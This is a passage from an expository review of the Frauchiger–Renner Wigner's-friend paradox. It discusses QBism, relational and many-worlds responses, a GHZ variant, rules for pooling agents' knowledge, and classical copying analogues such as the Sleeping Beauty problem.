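DeBrota, Fuchs and Schack (2020), in *Respecting One's Fellow*, give a further reason, which is that Wigner's measurement is a measurement of Bob. Frauchiger and Renner describe it from outside, with Wigner as the agent and Bob as part of the system. DeBrota and colleagues insist that Bob may also treat it as his own action on Wigner. He can then predict what he will read in Wigner's written record, but only from his own expectations about Wigner and the other laboratory, which the protocol doesn't specify. He cannot use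 the state that Alice or Wigner assigns to his laboratory, because he would then be assigning a quantum state to himself. That state would include probabilities for how he will answer when asked what he saw, and he is free to say "up", say "down" or do something else.

Agents can still learn from one another. DeBrota and colleagues say that a QBist decides case by case whether to adopt another agent's conclusion, and may ask other people for their probabilities and treat the answers as data. Scientists who work together on an experiment can count as a single agent with shared quantum states. The four participants in the Frauchiger–Renner thought experiment cannot form such a team, because they measure one another.

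Frauchiger and Renner classify QBism as a view that gives up C, and DeBrota and colleagues agree. It is less clear whether QBism keeps Q. Q applies when an agent has established that a system is in a certain state, but for a QBist there is no such fact to establish. If Alice's beliefs about a state, a measurement and its result conflict with the Born rule, she must change at least one of them, but the rule doesn't determine which. A QBist can accept Q as a condition on Alice's own confidence, but not as a way of finding out what Wigner will get.

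Carlo Rovelli's relational quantum mechanics also makes outcomes relative, but to any physical system, not just to agents who make decisions. In the account by Di Biagio and Rovelli that Walleghem and colleagues discuss, C holds only when contact with the surroundings has made a fact stable for the second system as well as the first. Alice's and Bob's results are not stable in this way for Ursula and Wigner, whose measurements require the alternatives to interfere.

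### The paradox without disturbed reasoners

Walleghem and colleagues show that the contradiction remains even when nobody uses Alice's or Bob's thoughts, which suggests that the trouble is not only that Alice and Bob are unreliable thinkers. They keep the same measurements and add a fifth agent, Zeno, who measures nothing. In a round where Ursula and Wigner both get ok, Ursula concludes that Bob saw up. Wigner concludes from his own ok that Alice saw heads, since tails and ok never occur together. Both tell Zeno, who knows from the joint state that heads and up never occur together.

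These are the facts that the gambler and the casino argued about, but the argument here is cleaner. Ursula, Wigner and Zeno are all classical agents, meaning nobody else in the experiment needs to describe them as quantum systems. Their memories stay intact, and they need C only for what they tell one another in ordinary conversation. This weaker C also holds in classical puzzles about memory loss that cause trouble for the original, such as the one in Gidney (2019), *The Frauchiger-Renner Paradox is a Sleeping Beauty Problem*.

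Aaronson's narrow objection, about thinking with a scrambled brain, therefore cannot settle the matter, but his wider point still applies. Ursula's conclusion is about what Bob would tell her if she asked before Wigner measured him, and Wigner's is about what Alice would tell him if he asked before Ursula measured her, but these cannot both happen in the same round.

Walleghem and colleagues also remove the need to wait for a lucky round. They add a third friend and a third superobserver, here Charlie and Valentina, and give the three friends one particle each from the state (|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√2. Physicists call this a GHZ state, after Greenberger, Horne and Zeilinger. Each friend measures their particle in one way and gets 0 or 1. Each superobserver then in effect undoes that measurement, measures the particle in a second way and also gets 0 or 1. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the results of Alice,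 Bob and Charlie, and *u*, *w* and *v* those of Ursula, Wigner and Valentina. The Born rule gives four certainties:

- *u* + *w* + *v* is even;
- *u* + *b* + *c* is odd;
- *a* + *w* + *c* is odd;
- *a* + *b* + *v* is odd.

When the last three lines are added, each friend's result appears twice and contributes an even number, so *u* + *w* + *v* must be odd, but the first line requires it to be even. The three superobservers can meet after any round, compare notes and find this contradiction, whereas the original argument needs a round in which both superobservers get "ok".

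From this experiment Walleghem and colleagues derive two theorems. The first, which they call the truth theorem, shows that three assumptions are incompatible:

- Quantum theory is universal, so superobservers can exist in principle.
- Every measurement that somebody performs has one absolute outcome.
- These outcomes never form a combination that an agent has ruled out by the Born rule, provided that the agent believes she could collect all the results involved.

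The second, the agreement theorem, drops the assumption that outcomes are absolute. Each agent may assign her own value to any result she believes she could obtain, and these values may differ between agents. Her values must still respect her use of the Born rule, and classical agents who talk to one another must agree on any result to which they have both assigned a value. Together, these assumptions again lead to a contradiction.

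Both theorems are weakest on which outcomes the agents believe they could collect. Ursula reasons about *b* and *c* because, for all she knows, she can still ask Bob and Charlie. Walleghem and colleagues allow that she may not even know that Wigner and Valentina exist. If she knew the whole protocol, as the agents in the original experiment do, she would also know that the others would make her check impossible. A critic could say that her prediction is unsafe because she wrongly believes she can still ask Bob and Charlie.

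Their own solution makes the check part of the prediction. Ursula may say, "If I asked Bob and Charlie, I would find that *b* + *c* has this parity, as long as nobody had altered our memories." Until she asks, she may not treat *b* and *c* as having values. Only someone who made a measurement, or who has a copy of the record, may assign a value to its outcome. They summarise this by extending a slogan of the physicist Asher Peres: "Unperformed experiments have no results, and unknown results have no values." In the GHZ experiment nobody asks the friends, so the four certainties never all apply to the same set of numbers.

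Walleghem and colleagues present the agreement theorem as a difficulty for QBism. If classical agents could disagree about outcomes, they say, a report that Alice got 0 would be useless until the listener knew whether the speaker had asked her or inferred the result. But a QBist need not give up agreement. DeBrota and colleagues also appeal to Peres, and they hold that an unperformed measurement has no outcome, even for an agent who is certain what it would be. So Ursula's probability of 1 is a bet on what she would experience if she asked Bob and Charlie, and she has no values for *b* and *c* to disagree about. This view is very close to the rule Walleghem and colleagues recommend.

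### Rules for pooling conclusions

Several proposals now offer a general test of when agents may combine what they know. They stop the original chain in different places.

| Proposal | What an agent may use | What it forbids in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Polychronakos | Conclusions of agents whom nobody will measure in superposition before the predicted result | Alice's certainty of fail, and Bob's adoption of it |
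| Baltag and Smets | Conclusions of agents whose information may survive somewhere | Adopting anything from Alice or Bob when their records are sure to be erased |
| Vilasini and Woods | Any prediction that states which systems it treats as quantum | Joining Ursula's inference to Alice's as if they rested on the same description |
| Ring | Statements true of the whole quantum state | Alice's claim about Wigner without the condition "if only tails were present" |
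| Walleghem and colleagues | Results whose record the agent has obtained | Treating "Bob saw up" as a fact when nobody has asked him |

Baltag and Smets object to dropping the axioms of epistemic logic, since these work in almost every other setting where agents exchange information. They instead restrict who counts as an observer. Alice is an admissible observer for Ursula if, as far as Ursula can know, some trace of Alice's information may always survive somewhere in the universe. Agents who are all admissible to one another can use the ordinary axioms. This restriction explains why C works in daily life, where people and instruments constantly leak information into their surroundings. It also allows Ursula and Wigner to pool their own results.

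They argue that even a suspected leak of the friend's result removes the contradiction between Wigner's description of the laboratory and his friend's. In their example, Wigner thinks there is a 1% chance that his friend has told an outsider the result, so his description includes a small probability for each definite record.

A suspicion this small removes the formal contradiction from the four-agent experiment, but it doesn't make the reasoning reliable. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Alice's result has leaked. When Ursula gets ok, the probability that Bob saw up is 50/51, or about 98%, so she is no longer certain and Q does not apply. If she followed the rest of the chain anyway, she would be at least 98% confident that Wigner will get fail, but the joint state gives him ok in 25 out of 51 such rounds, or about 49%. A good rule for pooling knowledge would have to block this inference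 too.

Vilasini and Woods propose that every statement specify its Heisenberg cut, the line between what the speaker treats as quantum and what she treats as classical. Alice treats her own result as classical when she predicts "fail", while Ursula treats Alice's whole laboratory as quantum when she infers "up". Del Rio and Renner call the framework promising. Walleghem and colleagues ask why the cut should matter to what happened if it is only a modelling choice, and they answer that it marks which records the speaker would actually have to obtain.

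Ring (2025), in *A Consistent Approach to Modeling Quantum Observers*, represents the agents by small quantum circuits and locates the error in Alice's first statement. She treats what he calls virtual knowledge, which is true of one component of a superposition, as absolute knowledge, which would be true of the whole state. She should say only that Wigner would get "fail" if the tails component were the entire state. Bob and Ursula can repeat this without becoming certain that Wigner will get "fail". Ring concludes that Q, C and S are all sound, though he keeps Q only by applying it to the whole state, much as Lazarovici and Hubert do.

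The difficulty is that Alice has to know the whole state. Ring grants that agents who don't know the details of the experiment may draw false conclusions, particularly if they don't know they are in a superposition. Del Rio and Renner want any new rules to be usable by an agent inside the world who has only partial information. They also want the rules to be unambiguous, consistent, physically justifiable and refutable by the experiments that could refute quantum theory.

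The record-based rule of Walleghem and colleagues handles partial information better, since an agent usually knows whether she has obtained a record. It also allows the step needed in cryptography, because Bob's public announcement gives Alice a copy of his setting. The rule would limit Ann only slightly. She could no longer say outright that she is muddy, only that she would see mud if she looked in a mirror, which she is free to do.

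## Does a measurement have one outcome? Many worlds and self-locating belief

In many-worlds theory, which Hugh Everett introduced in 1957, both of Alice's results occur. The theory applies unitary evolution to everything and never replaces a superposition with one of its alternatives. When Alice measures the coin, the state comes to contain a branch in which she sees heads and a branch in which she sees tails. Everettians, the theory's supporters, regard both branches as real. Each Alice sees a single result and notices nothing of the other. The theory appears to reject Assumption S outright, but an Everettian must still say which inference in the chain goes wrong, because allowing several outcomes is not enough to remove the contradiction.

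### Following the branches

After Alice and Bob have measured, the joint state has three branches: heads and down, tails and down, and tails and up. Each has a weight (the square of its amplitude) of 1/3. In ordinary life such branches practically never recombine. Steane (2026), in *The extended Wigner's friend, many- and single-worlds and reasoning from observation*, illustrates how hard it would be to recombine them with the example of a four-kilogram cat that spends one second in a superposition of two places ten centimetres apart. To find evidence of the superposition, experimenters would have to know or control the gravitational acceleration to within about 10⁻³³ metres per second squared.

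Ursula's measurement does reunite branches, because she tests Alice's laboratory for a superposition of heads and tails. When she gets ok, the heads and tails contributions to Bob's down result cancel, as they did in Bohmian mechanics. That leaves only up, so Wigner's chance of ok becomes 1/2. But the wave for heads was empty in Bohmian mechanics, while in many worlds it contains an Alice as real as the one who saw tails.

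Once Wigner has measured, there are four branches, one for each pair of superobserver outcomes. The amplitude of the branch with two oks is 1/(2√3), and it is the sum of three contributions of that size:

- +1/(2√3) from heads and down;
- −1/(2√3) from tails and down;
- +1/(2√3) from tails and up.

If we group the contributions to the amplitude by Alice's coin, those from tails cancel and the whole amplitude seems to come from heads. If we group them by Bob's spin, those from down cancel and the whole amplitude seems to come from up. But no branch had both heads and up. These are the gambler's and the casino's arguments about their bet, and Frauchiger and Renner wondered whether a judge might have to accept both as "alternative facts". An Everettian judge can reject both, because the branch in which the dispute takes place has no past in which the coin showed only one side.

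This is also why Alice's certainty does not carry over to Wigner. The Alice who saw tails is right that her branch, taken alone, leads to fail. But the Wigner who gets ok after Ursula's ok is not in a continuation of her branch alone. Steane says an Everettian must attach a condition to every prediction: "as long as future evolution does not undo what I have observed". With that condition, Alice's prediction is true, but nobody can use it in a round where Ursula measures Alice's laboratory.

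The same choice arises if quantum computers replace the friends. A programmer could make the machine that records tails output that Wigner will get fail, or output that it cannot tell, since its record is only one term in a larger state. Only the second program avoids the contradiction. Steane points out that the program determines the machine's output, so the output would not settle how to interpret quantum theory.

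Steane himself defends a single world. He reserves "observation" for events that leave a record that will never be erased. If Ursula can control Alice's laboratory well enough to measure it in this way, Alice has not observed anything in his sense. He admits that a believer in one world can never be sure that a record is permanent, just as an Everettian can never be sure that two branches will stay apart. In his view, the experiment refutes only the idea that a collapse can be real for the friend and not for the superobserver, and it gives no reason to favor either one world or many.

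### Which assumption do Everettians give up?

Frauchiger and Renner classify many-worlds theory as rejecting S, since both results of a measurement occur, but they put question marks against Q and C. Giving up S does not make the chain of inferences sound. In many-worlds theory, a result has probability 1 only if it occurs in every branch with any weight. If the chain were sound, there would be no branch in which Ursula and Wigner both get ok, but there is one, with a weight of 1/12. So some step that relies on Q or C must fail as well.

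According to Frauchiger and Renner, which one fails depends on how one defines branching. They doubt that Q survives if branching is an objective process, or if branches do not persist over time. The calculation above suggests why. If Alice's "fail" is a claim about what will happen in the world, she has used Q to reach a false conclusion. If it is a claim only about her own branch, Q may stand, but Bob and Ursula cannot adopt the claim as if it held for their branches, so C fails.

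Möckli and Spies Perraro (2024), in *Relative descriptors for quantum agents*, give an Everettian treatment that reaches a different conclusion. They argue that S holds, C fails, and Q emerges from unitary quantum theory rather than being a fundamental law. The disagreement about S is partly verbal, because they take S to require only that a measurement has a definite outcome from the viewpoint of the agent who makes it, which is true for every agent in every branch.

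Their reason for rejecting C also qualifies the picture of three tidy branches. They use the Heisenberg picture, a form of quantum mechanics where the state stays fixed and the measurable quantities change, to check whether two systems divide sharply into branches. A sharp division requires each record in one system to go with exactly one record in the other. Alice's memory and her coin meet this requirement, but Alice's memory and Bob's spin do not, because tails goes with both down and up. If we score heads with down and tails with up as +1, and the other pairings as −1, the average over the joint state is (1 − 1 + 1)/3 = 1/3, whereas a sharp division would give 1.

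On this account, worlds are local regions that spread through interactions, and they do not always form a tree of ever-dividing branches. Both of Alice's branches contribute to both of Wigner's outcomes through a region where no sharp division exists. Möckli and Spies Perraro argue that the contradiction arises only if we assume sharp branches throughout. Some Everettians would describe the laboratories differently, because they hold that classical branches exist only where information has leaked into the surroundings, and the experiment forbids such leaks.

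### Probability as uncertainty about one's branch

An Everettian who gives Wigner a chance of 1/2 has to explain what the number means, since both outcomes are certain to occur. Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll offer an explanation in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018). Suppose a measurement has just separated the branches, but the observer has not yet looked at the result. She may know the entire quantum state and still not know which branch she is in. This uncertainty is self-locating, meaning that it concerns where she is rather than what the world is like.

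Sebens and Carroll then need a rule for dividing her confidence among the branches. They assume that her credence about a measuring device should not depend on what happens to other systems elsewhere, and from this they derive the Born rule. Alice's coin, for example, produces two branches, so counting them would give heads a probability of 1/2. When Bob measures the spin in his own laboratory, the tails branch splits in two, leaving three branches with equal amplitudes. Sebens and Carroll argue that branches with equal amplitudes should get equal credence, so Alice's credence in heads should be 1/3. By their assumption, Bob's measurement should not change that credence, so it should have been 1/3 before he measured, as the Born rule says.

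The account works for Wigner, who could pause after his measurement and wonder which result he will see. It helps less with the Alice who has seen tails, because she already knows which branch she is in. She wants to know what will happen after Ursula has merged that branch with another.

Emily Adlam raises a more general objection in *Against Self-Location* (2024). She argues that when someone knows everything relevant about the world except which of several observers she is, rationality doesn't require her to divide her credence in any particular way. Her choice of credences then reflects only her practical goals. If Adlam is right, a reasonable person could reject Sebens and Carroll's principle, and the Born rule would need another justification.

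### Copying people without quantum theory

If the paradox involves agents who split and merge, some of it may come from the splitting rather than from quantum theory. In *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, Jones and Müller (2024) try to reproduce some of the paradox by copying people in a world that obeys classical physics.

Jones and Müller begin with an experimenter, Freya. A machine duplicates her while she sleeps, and one copy wakes in a blue room and the other in a green one. The machine then puts both back to sleep, erases their memories of the rooms and merges them into a single Freya. Before the experiment, Freya may wonder which colour she will see. Classical physics predicts everything an outsider could observe, but it doesn't give her a probability of seeing blue. Jones and Müller take this to mean that there is no single fact about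 what Freya saw. Kent, who had already studied copied friends in connection with the Local Friendliness theorem, holds instead that there are two facts, one for each copy, whereas the theorem allows only one.

Freya might settle on 1/2 using a principle from the philosopher Adam Elga. Under this principle, someone who knows what the world is like but cannot tell which of several people with the same experiences she is should give each possibility equal credence. In Elga's example, Dr. Evil is threatening the Earth when he receives a message saying that the Earth's defenders have made an exact duplicate of him, who is reading the same message, and that they will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should have a credence of 1/2 that he is the duplicate, and so he should surrender.

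Philosophers have mostly debated such reasoning through the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and an experimenter tosses a fair coin. On heads, he wakes her on Monday only. On tails, he wakes her on Monday, erases her memory of waking, and wakes her again on Tuesday. How confident should she be, on waking, that the coin landed heads? "Thirders", including Elga, say 1/3, because she could be in any of three awakenings that she cannot tell apart. "Halfers", including David Lewis, say 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake, so she has learned nothing about the coin.

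Jones and Müller build their main experiment on this problem. While Freya and Wigner sleep in a laboratory, a fair coin is tossed. If it lands heads, a machine turns Freya into M copies; otherwise she is not copied. Wigner is not copied in either case. Everyone then wakes up knowing the procedure but not how the coin landed.

To find Freya's credence in tails, imagine a large number N of such laboratories, each with its own Freya, Wigner and coin. About N/2 coins land heads, which makes NM/2 Freyas, and about N/2 land tails, which leaves N/2 Freyas. If a Freya gives equal credence to being any of them, her credence in tails is

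(N/2) / (NM/2 + N/2) = 1/(M + 1).

The same count for Wigner gives 1/2, since there is one of him in every laboratory. A further assumption extends the result to a single laboratory. If someone tells each Freya, before the toss, which laboratory she is in, her credence should stay the same because the information has no bearing on her coin, although she now faces only one toss.

If M = 2, Freya's credence in heads is 2/3, so a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads is worth almost 67 cents to her, and she should buy it for 66 cents. Wigner's credence is 1/2, so he should refuse it at that price. In 200 laboratories with 100 heads and 100 tails, 200 Freyas would gain 34 cents each and 100 would lose 66 cents each, for a total profit of $2. If the Wigners bought tickets too, they would lose $32 in total.

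With M = 99, Freya is 99% confident of heads and Wigner still 50%, although they know the same facts, use the same theory and are about to look at the same coin. Jones and Müller derive a theorem from this. Three assumptions cannot all hold in the experiment:

- Elga's indifference principle is correct.
- Credences do not change on learning irrelevant information, such as the number of one's laboratory.
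- An agent who is certain that another agent, with the same theory and the same knowledge, is "pretty sure" of a result may be pretty sure of it too.

The last is a version of C for high probabilities instead of certainty.

Jones and Müller trace the conflict to a property they call Restriction A, which a theory has if, for some experiments, it gives no joint probabilities for the observations of all the agents. In a single laboratory, Freya sees tails exactly when Wigner does, so any joint probabilities would have to give the two events the same probability. But their probabilities are 1/(M + 1) and 1/2, which differ whenever M is greater than 1. The four-agent experiment has no joint probabilities either, because they would have to divide the 1/12 probability of two oks among the possible records of Alice and Bob, and the three impossible pairs of outcomes rule out every combination.

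In a theory that predicts everything observable, Restriction A can apply only where no outsider could collect all the observations. Ursula's measurement makes collecting them impossible because it erases Alice's record. Copying Freya also makes it impossible, because an outsider cannot say which copy's observation counts as hers. Nobody can copy a person, but Jones and Müller note that one could copy a mind simulated on an ordinary computer. They expect such copying to become feasible far sooner than running a simulated mind on a quantum computer, where a thought that takes a person one second might take centuries.

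### How close is the analogy?

A halfer can block the argument by holding that Freya's credence in tails stays at 1/2 however many copies the coin might produce, so that she and Wigner agree. The ticket does not prove the halfer wrong. The Freyas profit as a group because each laboratory with heads contains two ticket holders, and a halfer can accept this while still thinking that heads and tails were equally likely. Jones and Müller report Berry Groisman's view that halfers and thirders answer different questions. Suppose someone tosses a coin repeatedly, putting one green ball in a box for each heads and two red balls for each tails. The chance of putting in a green ball is 1/2 on each toss, but the chance of later drawing a green one approaches 1/3.

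Jones and Müller do not insist on Elga's principle, which they point out cannot work for infinitely many copies. Müller has proposed a different rule, which favours whichever future best continues the pattern of an agent's past observations. The choice matters greatly in cosmology, where some models predict that brains formed by random fluctuations, complete with false memories, vastly outnumber ordinary ones. Elga's principle implies that people in such a universe should expect their surroundings to give way to random radiation at any moment, whereas Müller's rule implies that they should expect life to go on as usual.

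Even for a thirder, this conflict is milder than the original. Freya and Wigner have different credences, but neither is certain of anything. C transfers only certainty, so it doesn't apply for any finite M, and the theorem needs the stronger conflict. If the coin turns out to have landed tails, Freya is surprised, whereas Wigner in the original experiment sees a result he was certain would not occur. Jones and Müller also concede that the disagreement looks less paradoxical if each agent asks, "Will I find myself in a world where the coin shows heads?" Freya and Wigner can answer differently because "I" refers to a different person for each of them.

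Copying also cannot reproduce the quantum probabilities. Adding copies of Freya can only increase the number of people who see a given result, whereas the heads branch in the original experiment cancels part of the tails branch. Physicists express this difference through Bell inequalities, which limit how strongly distant results can be correlated if each particle's results are fixed in advance and unaffected by distant choices of measurement. The probabilities in Hardy's paradox, and therefore those in the four agents' experiment, violate a Bell inequality, but those in Freya's experiment do not.

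Walleghem and colleagues distinguish quantum from classical puzzles differently. They use a weaker condition than C, which requires classical agents who talk to one another to agree about outcomes. This condition still holds in the classical puzzles that cause trouble for C. It also holds for Freya and Wigner, who will agree on how the coin landed once they have looked at it, however much their credences differ beforehand. But in the GHZ version of the paradox, even this weaker condition helps produce a contradiction.

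Jones and Müller reply that they set out to reproduce a feature of the paradox, not its statistics. They compare this with popular accounts of entanglement, which often describe two electrons whose spins are always opposite. A pair of shoes in two separate boxes shows the same kind of correlation, so correlation alone is not peculiar to quantum theory, although some strengths of it are. They think the same is true of the lack of joint probabilities. They therefore argue that anyone who thinks copying misses the point should define the point precisely enough to prove that no classical experiment could reproduce it. They allow that some versions of the paradox may be better suited to this, such as the GHZ version, which requires consistency only among results that agents have actually communicated.
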